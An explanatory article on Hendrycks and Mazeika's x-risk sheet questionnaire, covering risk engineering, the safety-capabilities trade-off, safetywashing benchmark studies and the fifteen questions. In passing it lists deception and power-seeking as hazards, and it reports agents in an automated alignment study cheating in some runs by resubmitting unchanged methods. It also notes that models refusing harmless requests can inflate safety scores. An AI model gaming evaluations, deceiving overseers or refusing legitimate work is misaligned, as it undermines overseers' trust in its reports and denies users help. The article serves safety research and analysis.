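# X-Risk Sheets: Hendrycks and Mazeika's Questionnaire on How AI Research Affects Existential Risk

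## The 2022 paper and its view of risk

An x-risk sheet is a fifteen-question form that machine-learning researchers fill in and print with their paper to explain how their work bears on existential risk from artificial intelligence. An existential risk, or x-risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential, for example through human extinction or a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Dan Hendrycks, then at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mantas Mazeika, then at the University of Illinois, proposed the form in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They posted the first version of the paper on 13 June 2022 and the seventh on 20 September.

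Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote for mainstream machine-learning researchers, such as those building image classifiers or game-playing agents, who may want to claim that a result makes future AI less dangerous. In 2022 there was no standard way to make such a claim, and readers had little to check it against. Hendrycks and Mazeika complained that the field relied on unsystematic analysis of hazards. Engineers responsible for aircraft, reactors and chemical plants had spent decades working out how to think about rare disasters. The body of the paper is therefore a primer on those engineers' ideas, applied to what the paper calls strong AI, meaning AI at about human level. The questionnaire itself takes up only an appendix.

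### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger with the potential to harm: a toxic chemical, say, or an AI system pursuing a badly chosen goal. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or other systems come into contact with the hazard. Vulnerability is whatever makes them more susceptible to damage once they do. A tail risk is a risk with a low probability and very large consequences. Hendrycks and Mazeika tie the first three terms together in what they call a notional equation:

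Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here means how severe and widespread the danger is. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of a chemical plant that might leak. The owners can lower the hazard by switching to less dangerous chemicals, lower exposure by building the plant far from where people live, or lower vulnerability by giving the workers protective clothing.

The "×" means only that the factors interact, so each matters more when the others are large. For example, protective clothing does much more good at a plant that handles chlorine than at one that handles only water. The terms have no units, and Hendrycks and Mazeika do not expect anyone to multiply three numbers.

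Hendrycks and Mazeika match each factor to a branch of AI safety research. Alignment research lowers the hazard by trying to give systems the right aims. Robustness research lowers vulnerability by making systems hold up under attack or in unusual conditions. Monitoring research leaves the hazard unchanged but lowers exposure, because operators who spot a danger early can avoid it. Anomaly detection, the paper's running example, belongs to monitoring. An anomaly detector flags unusual inputs or behaviour so that a person can review the case or the system can fall back on a cautious routine.

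The comparison with the plant is imperfect because a capable AI system with bad aims might well search for the weak spot in its overseers' defences, whereas leaking chlorine does not seek out the worker without a mask. Researchers can then no longer treat hazard and vulnerability as separate problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika also allow for a fourth term, the ability to cope with an accident or recover from it, which divides the product of the other three. After an existential catastrophe that ability is zero by definition. Taken literally, the equation would then give an infinite risk, but the sensible reading is only that recovery is impossible, so plans must rely entirely on prevention.

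### Nines of reliability

For the probability of failure the authors do use arithmetic. Engineers often state reliability by counting nines. If p is the probability that a system gets through some period without an accident, then its nines of reliability are

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

so that 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who in *Nines of safety* (2021) proposed the unit as a cure for the way percentages mislead. Success rates of 98% and 99% look alike, yet the second means half as many failures, a difference of 0.3 nines. Between 50% and 51% the difference is 0.01 nines, which is to say nothing much.

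If each year independently has a 1 − p probability of failure, the expected wait for the first failure is 1/(1 − p) = 10^k years.

| Yearly chance of no catastrophe | Nines | Expected years until catastrophe | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 2 | 100 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 4 | 10,000 | 99% |

Raising yearly survival from 99% to 99.9% therefore lengthens a civilisation's expected survival from about 100 years to about 1,000. This is why Hendrycks and Mazeika think existential risk differs from other risks. When people can recover from a failure, each extra nine brings a smaller benefit. The third nine prevents nine failures in every thousand trials and the fourth prevents fewer than one, so an engineer's effort is eventually better spent elsewhere. An existential catastrophe ends the series of trials altogether, so the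 benefit of each extra nine grows. The third adds 900 years of expected survival and the fourth adds 9,000. Diego Zamalloa-Chion points out in *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* (2025) that engineers already insist on very high probabilities of safety when the stakes fall far short of extinction.

The calculation is correct, but the tenfold gain appears only if the improvement holds in every future year. Suppose yearly survival is 99% and some safety work raises it to 99.9% for one year, after which it falls back. Expected survival rises from 100 years to 100.9. A research programme that sustains the improvement for a decade adds about nine years. Those are good results, but far short of the 900 years a permanent improvement would add, and a single paper's contribution will usually be closer to the one-year case.

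The calculation also assumes that the years are independent, and Tao warns that his rules for repeated risks are crude when the risks are not independent. His example is a workforce in which trained people never fail at a task and untrained people always do. If one worker is picked at random, the chance of failure is the same whether that worker does the task once or a hundred times. Some AI risk may be like this. Someone who is 99% sure that a certain design will stay under control permanently, and 1% sure that it will escape in its first year, has two nines of safety for both that year and the century. The calculation also treats p as known, although there is no record of existential catastrophes from which to estimate it.

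Hendrycks and Mazeika use the word "reliability", but they count accidents avoided, so they are really measuring safety, and Tao's own name for the unit was better. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), which they cite, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue that reliability and safety are different properties and that neither implies the other. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. Plants of the Chernobyl design had a calculated mean time between failures of 10,000 years, which is four nines a year on Tao's scale. A researcher who reads "reliability" in the engineer's sense could mistakenly count the nines of a component.

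### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Hendrycks and Mazeika move from that distinction to the systems view of accidents, which they take mainly from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The older view treats an accident as a chain of events in which one part's failure causes another's until somebody gets hurt. The investigator traces the chain back to the root cause. Leveson (2004) grants that this works for broken physical parts and for fairly simple systems, but argues that systems built since the Second World War exceed its limits.

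Leveson and colleagues hold that a valve's reliability can be judged on its own, but its safety depends on the rest of the plant. They give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. When the spacecraft deployed its legs during the descent, the movement produced spurious signals, as engineers would expect. The software treated the signals as touchdown, as its programmers had been instructed, and shut off the engines, and the lander crashed. In their account, the legs, the software and the engines all performed as specified, and the fault lay in an interaction that the designers had not considered. They find the same pattern among people in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, where those responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable each made decisions that were reasonable within their own area.

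Backups have the same problem. Under Tao's rules, an independent precaution that works 90% of the time adds one nine to an activity's existing safety. The space shuttle Challenger had a second O-ring behind the first, but when the first failed, it caused the second to fail too. Worse, Leveson and colleagues report that the spare ring made managers confident enough to launch in cold weather.

Some of the causes in these stories had little to do with the machinery. Before the loss of another shuttle, Columbia, NASA gave the programme's employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline for the space station. Although nobody could trace the breach in Columbia's wing directly to the screensaver, Leveson and colleagues reasonably cite it as a source of pressure against safety.

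Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the distinction between direct and diffuse effects to research. A paper has a direct effect if it acts on a specific hazard or failure, and a diffuse effect if it acts on background factors such as safety culture, the cost of safety features, standards or incident reporting. People who worry about existential risk tend to ask how, step by step, a paper would stop a catastrophe. Hendrycks and Mazeika think this question is fair but leaves out most of what has made other dangerous technologies safer. For example, an anomaly detector might catch a model that has developed a goal nobody gave it, or a person misusing a model, which would be a direct effect. But work on detectors also gives operators better monitoring tools, lets them study near-misses, and gets ordinary researchers used to thinking about rare events. A reviewer who considers only direct effects would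 give no credit for these benefits.

If indirect effects count, researchers can claim some benefit for almost any work. For example, a faster training library lets safety researchers run more experiments, and a more impressive chatbot makes the public take AI seriously. Hendrycks and Mazeika partly address this by asking that a diffuse effect run through a recognised contributing factor, one with a history in other industries. Researchers cannot test these factors by comparing many existential catastrophes, so the record from other industries is the best evidence available. Hendrycks and Mazeika also ask researchers to show that a paper improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, which would probably disqualify the training library.

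The evidence from other fields is weaker than it looks, though. Several factors on Hendrycks and Mazeika's list come from studies of "high reliability organizations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run dangerous operations with few accidents. These factors include a reluctance to simplify and a habit of letting expert staff on the spot make decisions. Leveson and colleagues criticise the researchers behind these studies for choosing organisations with good safety records and then crediting their practices. The researchers also chose organisations with stable technology and nearly complete technical knowledge, and machine learning has neither. Leveson's team doubts, too, that front-line staff always know enough to decide safely. For example, a pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy airport may fly towards an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

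So the systems view is a good reason not to judge research by its direct effects alone, but it doesn't settle which claims about diffuse effects to believe. When a paper is connected to a safer system only through many weak steps, the research can also drift from its purpose without anyone noticing. That leaves plenty of room for what critics would call safetywashing, or presenting work as better for AI safety than it is.

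### Eight hazards, and how work done now could affect them

The authors name eight hazards and failure modes, which they call speculative:

- weaponization: states or rogue actors build weapons with AI, or hand it control of existing ones
- enfeeblement: people cede so much work to AI that they lose their skills and then their say
- eroded epistemics: mass-produced persuasion and disinformation ruin collective judgement
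- proxy misspecification: a system pursues a measurable stand-in for what people value, to an extreme
- value lock-in: a small group uses AI to fix its own values in place for good
- emergent functionality: a system turns out to have abilities or goals that its designers did not foresee
- deception: a system misleads its overseers because doing so serves its goals
- power-seeking behaviour: a system gathers power because power helps with almost any goal

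Hendrycks and Mazeika write that anomaly detection bears on half of these risks. It could detect suspicious shipments to weapons facilities, a proxy that a system is gaming, a new ability, or signs of deception. The list mixes outcomes such as value lock-in, behaviours such as deception, and uses such as weaponization. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, instead sorts the dangers by origin: malicious use, a race between developers, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Risk* page lists accidental leaks, theft and a failure to invest in safety research under organisational risks. The 2022 paper treats organisational problems as background factors rather than as a category of danger.

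Strong AI did not exist in 2022, so a paper written then could influence it only indirectly. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend working on small, measurable versions of the expected problems, because researchers can test ideas on them quickly and discard the bad ones. They see little value in trying to design a perfectly safe system on a whiteboard. Practitioners of every high-risk technology know that some risk remains, so Hendrycks and Mazeika think the goal should be to add "nines" of reliability, such as by going from 99% to 99.9%. Hendrycks kept this view. His later textbook, the AI Safety Book, calls AI safety a "wicked problem" in the *Conclusion* to its chapter on complex systems, one that needs continuing effort and has no final solution.

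Hendrycks and Mazeika also want safety built in early. They cite the internet as a warning, since its designers gave little thought to security and everyone has dealt with the consequences since. They also cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, which found that about 75 percent of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), engineers make 70 to 90 percent of safety-related design decisions in the early stages. When Leveson and colleagues modelled NASA's plans to return to the Moon, they found that rushing the work improved the schedule by less than 2 percent and greatly harmed safety, while early attention to safety improved both schedule and budget. These figures concern single engineering projects with a design phase that ends, whereas a research field has no such phase and may discard its whole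 approach. Hendrycks and Mazeika admit that earlier empirical work would lose much of its intellectual value if the paradigm changed, though they expect the gains in safety culture to last.

Research can also reduce risk by making safety features more useful or less harmful to performance. Whoever builds strong AI will weigh each feature against the performance it takes away, so these improvements make adoption more likely. Attackers, whether human or AI, also weigh effort against reward. Closing a vulnerability makes an attack harder, which will lead some of them to give up, even though it rarely makes the attack impossible.

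Finally, Hendrycks and Mazeika want methods ready for a crisis. They quote the economist Milton Friedman's remark that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas that are "lying around". Their example is again anomaly detection, where researchers began work on detectors for deep learning early, so the methods are more mature than they would otherwise have been. After a future accident, these methods might be simple and reliable enough for a regulator to require.

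Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to choose among problems by weighing importance, neglectedness and tractability together. In what they call rough estimates, they give anomaly detection three out of three for importance and two for each of the others. They warn against dropping a problem merely because others are working on it. The scheme is a guide for one person deciding what to do next. If a whole field followed it, researchers would abandon the crowded problems, which would soon become neglected.

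## Weighing safety gains against capability gains

Researchers can often improve an anomaly detector by training a better image classifier. But this also makes the system more capable in general, which could make the world safer or more dangerous. Hendrycks and Mazeika think researchers are confused about which work clearly reduces existential risk because this problem has been neglected. They want authors to weigh a paper's gain in safety against its gain in general capabilities, meaning how well a model does on typical tasks of prediction, reasoning and decision making.

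Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety research should deliver more safety than would have come by default. They give three reasons. Greater capability can help or harm safety, because a smarter model makes fewer mistakes but can also do more damage, whether in pursuit of its own aims or in the hands of a malicious user. Many of the metrics used to measure safety rise with capability. And many other people are already doing capability research.

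The premises support only a modest version of this conclusion. If capability has mixed effects, an author should not count a capability gain as a safety gain. But mixed effects might cancel out, in which case a capability gain would be no reason to mark a paper down either. Counting it against a paper requires a further premise, that faster progress is bad on balance, perhaps because it leaves less time to prepare. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that some safety work can hasten the onset of AI risks, but they do not argue for this further premise at any length, and much of the later dispute is about it.

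Hendrycks and Mazeika give examples of advances that improve both capabilities and safety. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large general dataset before learning its particular task, makes models more accurate, more robust and easier to monitor. An agent that understands the world better can accomplish more and is less likely to cause unintended side effects.

Some researchers pursue safety by training models to give the kinds of answers people choose when comparing them. But users prefer smarter models, so a system trained on preferences about summaries or computer code gets better at summarising and coding. Work on truthfulness can also improve capabilities, because truthfulness combines accuracy, which developers already work on, with calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty (asserting only what the model believes). Hendrycks and Mazeika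 therefore advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty, and to model lasting human values such as friendship and knowledge instead of preferences about tasks.

Hendrycks notes in a forum post he co-wrote that even honesty research could increase capabilities, because a lie detector might uncover hidden knowledge that developers could use to improve a model. He expects research on making models averse to power to lower general capabilities, because it takes options away from the models. That avoids the problem of capability gains, but it also gives companies and armies a reason not to adopt the results.

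### Two standards

Hendrycks and Mazeika blend two recommendations: improving the safety-capabilities balance, which they also call a ratio, and, for more cautious researchers, avoiding capabilities externalities altogether. These externalities are increases in general capabilities as a side effect of safety research.

An invented example shows the difference between safety gains and capability gains. A researcher starts from model A and builds B, C and D, and each model gets separate scores for safety and capability.

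| Model | Safety | Capability | Safety ÷ capability | The same, counting capability from 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 1.20 | 6.00 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| D | 75 | 60 | 1.25 | 3.75 |

B meets both standards and C meets neither. D meets the first standard because it has the best ratio of the four, but it fails the second because it is ten points more capable than A.

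One reason to distrust the ratio is that it depends on where each scale's zero is set, as the last column shows. Suppose a model could score 40 on the capability test by guessing, so that only points above 40 reflect ability. D's ratio then falls from the best to worse than A's, although the models have not changed. Guessing earns points on real tests too, such as about 25 percent on a multiple-choice exam with four options. B beats A wherever the zeros are set, because its capability is the same as A's.

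Hendrycks and Mazeika introduce the ratio with the words "so to speak", and they probably did not expect anyone to divide one score by the other. Their phrase about what would have happened by default suggests a better test, which is to compare a model's safety score with that of ordinary models of the same capability. If ordinary progress runs from A to C, an ordinary model with a capability of 60 would also score 60 for safety. D beats that default by 15 points and B beats its own by 10, and moving the zero points of the scales changes neither margin. D is the better result by this test, though anyone who worries about the pace of AI will still object to its ten extra points of capability.

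*Pragmatic AI Safety*, the forum series that includes Hendrycks's post, defends the stricter standard on practical grounds, arguing that safety research that advances capabilities is "not safely scalable to a broader research ...". A small team might be careful when accepting capability gains in exchange for safety gains, but if thousands of researchers are allowed to do the same, many will judge the trade badly.

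### The recommended measurement

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers whose paper claims to improve the balance between safety and capability to measure both how much their method improves a safety metric and how much it changes scores that usually correlate with general capability. Their examples of such scores are the reward an agent earns in Atari video games and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

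Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with a plot of image classifiers' ImageNet accuracy against their skill at detecting anomalies. They measure detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random anomaly as more suspicious than a random normal image, so guessing scores 50 percent. More accurate classifiers tend to detect anomalies better, and the points lie around a rising line. A method that only improves accuracy moves a model along this line and makes it no safer than expected for its accuracy. Other methods lift detection above the line with little change in accuracy. If the trend holds, even a perfect classifier would reach only about 88 percent AUROC, so the field needs methods that lift detection above the line.

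The plot is good evidence that safety and capability don't have to improve together in this one task. It is weaker as a template for evaluating other research, because ImageNet accuracy would miss a gain in planning or a technique that makes training cheaper. Hendrycks and Mazeika also ask whether a method *can be used* to raise capabilities. Comparing scores before and after applying the method doesn't settle this, because someone else may later use it differently.

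### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Two years later, a team that included Hendrycks and Mazeika tested the second premise on language models in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024). They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Each model's overall capability score was the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varied most across the models, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in scores. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

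Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is hard to tell apart from a capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low. In this selection from their results, a higher score always means a safer model:

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
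| Recognising everyday moral judgements | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting human-written prompts that try to defeat safeguards | HarmBench | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

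Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A company could improve its scores on these by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety.

The results support what Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote about preferences and truthfulness, but cast more doubt on their advice about what to study instead. Scores on ETHICS, a test of knowledge of human values that Hendrycks helped create, correlated with capabilities about as strongly as scores on TruthfulQA. For calibration, the result depended on the metric. The Brier score, a common measure that mixes calibration with accuracy, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a purer measure of calibration error had a correlation of 0.20. Ren and colleagues reasonably conclude that verbal arguments are a poor guide and that researchers should measure the correlation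 with capabilities. They did not test anomaly detection, the 2022 paper's main example.

Their correlations are across models. A high one suggests that a more capable model will usually get a better safety score, but it doesn't show whether work on safety increases capability, which is what a capabilities externality is. Someone could train a fixed model to stop repeating misconceptions while leaving its other abilities alone, and the higher TruthfulQA score would then be a real improvement. Ren and colleagues discuss the norm of holding the model fixed, but they expect researchers to abandon it once a benchmark becomes popular.

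*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, and the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to be bad at answering harmless ones. An author could therefore make the balance between safety and capability look better by reporting only refusals, even though the model might just have become less willing to help anyone.

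In a subset of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues also found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. Some of the high correlations in the 2024 study may therefore reflect a common format, such as multiple choice, as well as common ability.

An author who tests a method on only a handful of models could also easily report a relation that disappears with a larger sample. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. Across 20 models, the correlation with a general-knowledge exam was 0.71 when the score gave credit for judging both safe and unsafe records correctly. When only the safe records counted, the correlation was 0.85 on the first nine models they tested but 0.16 across all 20.

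*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and capability. It measured capability by LMArena rating, which is based on people's votes between two models' answers. Ren and colleagues had used the same leaderboard, under its earlier name, as a benchmark of alignment. Unless researchers agree on whether a score measures safety or capability, they cannot tell whether a paper has improved the balance between the two.

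### Should safety researchers leave capability to others?

Some researchers say they must advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems, since a weak model may not reason well enough to show the behaviour that worries them. This is one of three objections Hendrycks and Mazeika answer. They reply that researchers can already work on many neglected and tractable problems, and that safety researchers can let the rest of the field build stronger models and then use them.

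This is a good reply for a researcher choosing a project, though it relies on other people doing the work that the researcher is supposed to avoid. Recent evidence supports both sides. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, looked at the scores and tried again. The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the gains carried over to larger models and to tests the agents had not seen.

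For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and each winning method was the best of roughly 150. Even so, the models of 2022 could not have done this kind of work, so capability gains have helped safety research.

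Safety researchers did not necessarily have to supply that capability. Chen and colleagues used an existing general-purpose model, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. In a further experiment, they had a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The corrected model reached a safety score of 65 percent, against 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Safety researchers may therefore manage with tools slightly behind the frontier. But two of the three authors worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, so their own company was "the rest of the field" that supplied the capability.

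The study also falls short of the measurement that Hendrycks and Mazeika asked for. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following, but they set no limit on increases. Model C from the invented example would have passed, and so would a method that mainly made a model more capable.

The second objection is that a lab with good motives should race ahead and build strong AI before less careful rivals do. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any lab can reliably keep a large lead, and they add that a lab with such a lead might still do more good by putting extra resources into safety. They give no evidence about leads, and they don't consider a lab that only wants to stay near the front, where it can study the newest models and influence its competitors. That lab's case doesn't depend on winning, so it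 needs a separate answer. But people who enjoy building powerful systems are poor judges of whether they ought to. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a proposal posted online, raises the worry that researchers' relaxed attitudes come from motivated reasoning and groupthink.

Another worry is that safety work creates false confidence, leading companies to release models earlier. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many companies in 2022 had no credible safety effort, and that the field should guard against false security in future. This postpones the objection without refuting it, and automated research has since made it more pressing. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that such research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, so developers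 would wrongly believe they had aligned a model. Chen and colleagues' monitor caught agents cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, a figure that excludes any cheating it missed. Most of the detected cheating involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

### The case of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form of training on user preferences, and safety researchers did much of the early work on it. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argues that researchers can hardly study a method's deeper failures until somebody has built the simple version. He also thinks that safety researchers add little to total progress in capabilities, because they are few and are not trying to speed it up. He expects that any progress they did hold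 back would come later, in a faster and more abrupt burst.

One commenter replied that ChatGPT alone had been worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and gave RLHF most of the credit for its success. Christiano gave more weight to its conversational format, its easy access and the public's surprise at how good language models had become. He estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, advanced AI would have arrived between one and four weeks later. Both men made clear that their figures were guesses. But the effect they were debating came through products and investment, which a benchmark such as ImageNet would not have measured.

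Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the weaker of the two standards. *A note about differential technological development* (2022) responds to researchers who say their work advances alignment more than capabilities. Soares imagines that most alignment research can be split among many people working at once, but that a few parts each need 25 years of work in sequence. If human-level AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal because it leaves only 24 years for those parts, even if it also completes all the parallel work. Model D, which has the best ratio in the table, could be this kind of research.

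Soares's example supplies the premise missing from the 2022 argument, a reason why speed itself could be harmful. Whether to accept it depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. Christiano expects most effective safety work to come late, when researchers have systems close to the dangerous ones, in which case losing a few weeks early on matters little. The speed of Chen and colleagues' agents supports his view for failures that already have a benchmark. Soares is more worried about problems that nobody yet knows how to measure, and for those a few hours of automated trial and error cannot replace years of thought.

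## The fifteen questions and the authors' own examples

Researchers fill in an x-risk sheet by applying these ideas about risk and capability to one of their own papers. The sheet has eight questions on the paper's long-term impact, six on the balance between safety and capability, and one for anything else. Seven need a written answer and eight are tick boxes. Each tick in the impact section is a reason to doubt that the work will influence advanced AI, and each tick in the balance section is a reason to doubt that it improves the balance.

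The sheet has no score, and no number of crossed boxes makes a paper fail. Hendrycks and Mazeika state at the top of the form that no single answer decides whether a paper is relevant to reducing existential risk. They also tell authors to leave a box empty if its question doesn't apply, so an empty box may mean either "no" or "not applicable". The boxes on the blank form are already crossed, so an author who forgets to clear them will report all eight faults by mistake.

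### Long-term impact

1. Overview: how the authors intend the work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI
2. Direct effects: which hazards, vulnerabilities or failure modes it acts on directly
3. Diffuse effects: which background factors it acts on
4. What's at stake: a future scenario in which this line of research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life or, failing that, do a great deal of good
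5. Result fragility (tick box): whether the findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions, lack a demonstration on leading-edge tasks or models, or depend heavily on hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training
6. Problem difficulty (tick box): whether it is implausible that any practical system could ever do the task much better than people
7. Human unreliability (tick box): whether the approach depends strongly on handcrafted features, expert supervision or human reliability
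8. Competitive pressures (tick box): whether the approach gives up a lot of intelligence, other general capability or economic value

The first answer should sketch the case for the work. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that authors also address likely objections or say what would change their minds. For questions 2 and 3, they supply lists to choose from, with more than twenty hazards and vulnerabilities and more than thirty background factors, including whistleblowers and job rotation. A newcomer would probably not have thought of job rotation. But authors can easily answer by copying phrases from these lists, and most of the answers in Hendrycks and Mazeika's own examples are lists without explanation. One names "audits" without explaining how the paper would improve them.

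Question 4 separates research that could prevent a catastrophe that kills many people from research that is only beneficial. This distinction differs from the one between existential and other risks. A disaster might kill millions and still allow a recovery, and a regime that fixed its values in place forever could ruin humanity's prospects without any sudden loss of life. Researchers who work on value lock-in may therefore have to answer the second half of the question, which covers research that is only beneficial.

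Hendrycks and Mazeika include Question 5 because fragile results are less likely to influence how AI develops. Deep learning has many plausible ideas, so they place little value on untested solutions.

A tick on question 6 means that human-level AI may make the work obsolete. If people already do a task about as well as it can be done, an AI that matches people in general will do it well too, without the special method that researchers developed years earlier. If machines could far surpass people at the task, there will still be plenty to do after human-level AI arrives. This argument assumes that human-level AI will match people at the relevant task, which it might not. It also leaves out any harm that the method could prevent in the meantime.

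Question 7 draws on the "bitter lesson" and Gilb's law. The bitter lesson is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods built on human knowledge tend to lose to general methods that exploit more computing power. Gilb's law holds that any system that depends on human reliability is unreliable. A safeguard that relies on a tired employee reading every warning would get a tick because of Gilb's law.

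Question 8 is about adoption. A company with close competitors will be tempted to drop a safety feature that makes its product worse, so a tick is evidence that the method will need firm regulation before anyone relies on it.

### The safety-capabilities balance

9. Overview: how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities
10. Red teaming: a way in which the work hastens general capabilities or the onset of existential risks
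11. General tasks (tick box): whether it advances tasks that capability researchers usually work on
12. General goals (tick box): whether it improves, or helps research towards, any of nineteen listed capabilities or similar ones
13. Correlation with general aptitude (tick box): whether general cognitive ability or level of education is known to be a strong predictor of the skill in people
14. Safety via capabilities (tick box): whether it advances safety along with, or as a result of, advances in other capabilities or in the study of AI
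15. Other: any clarifications or uncertainties worth mentioning

The easiest way to answer question 9 is to argue that the work improves safety and has no appreciable effect on capability. Question 10 then requires the authors to argue against their own position. "Red teaming" is a military and security term for attacking your own side's plans to find their weak points.

Boxes 11 and 12 are for signs of capabilities externalities, which Hendrycks and Mazeika count against a paper, though not decisively. The list in question 12 includes prediction, classification, efficiency, reasoning and planning. It also includes helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions, so box 12 would apply to most papers on training models to please their users. That follows from the argument that users prefer smarter models.

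For question 13, Hendrycks and Mazeika use people as a guide to AI, because people are the general intelligences that already exist. If people who are good at solving unfamiliar abstract problems also tend to be good at some skill, that skill will probably improve as AI becomes more capable, with or without safety researchers. Honesty would pass this test if clever people are no more honest than others. Hendrycks reasons similarly in a forum post about AI systems that could do moral philosophy. He treats philosophical reasoning as distinct from raw intelligence because, he says, educated people with high IQs are not especially good at it. He gives no data for this, and many authors will also answer question 13 from impressions.

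Skills that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines. Ren and colleagues later tested this more directly by calculating correlations across language models, and an author today has far more models to compare than an author in 2022 did.

A tick in box 14 indicates relatively high side effects on capability, which Hendrycks and Mazeika consider unnecessary. Read literally, the question's phrase "the study of AI" covers every paper in the field, but none of the five examples has a tick here, so the question must have a narrower meaning.

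### A worked example: adversarial training

The first completed sheet is for *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. An attacker can fool an ordinary image classifier with changes to the pixels that a person would hardly notice. In adversarial training, the researchers search for the most damaging small change to each training image and then train the classifier on the changed image. They look for the model settings θ that minimise the average, over all training images, of

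max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where x is an image, y is its correct label, ε is the limit on the size of the change, and L measures the classifier's error.

Robustness affects existential risk indirectly. A future AI might pursue a proxy, such as a learned score for how well an action serves human values. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare this AI to an attacker with full access to the scoring model, because it will find actions that exploit every flaw in the score. A robust scoring model would make it harder for the AI to score well without doing what people want.

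They concede that the measure of distance that works for images may be irrelevant to such proxies, but think the method could work for them with a suitable measure. That condition is important because, although everyone agrees that a picture of a cat still shows a cat after every pixel changes slightly, there is no comparable rule for which changes to a plan of action should leave its moral score the same.

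For question 2, Hendrycks and Mazeika list reduced vulnerability, proxy gaming, proxy misspecification and an AI that aggressively carries out the wrong routine. For question 3, they list defence in depth, the cost of safety features, monitoring tools that withstand attack, and a safety culture helped by a new metric. For question 4, they describe an AI that has power over many lives and games its objective.

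Boxes 5 and 7 are empty. Box 6 is ticked without explanation. The reason is presumably that the small changes don't fool people, so a human-level system might not need the method. But Hendrycks writes in his post that general progress in AI barely helps with adversarial robustness, and that no model had human-level robustness even on MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits. So an AI could match people at most tasks and still have this weakness.

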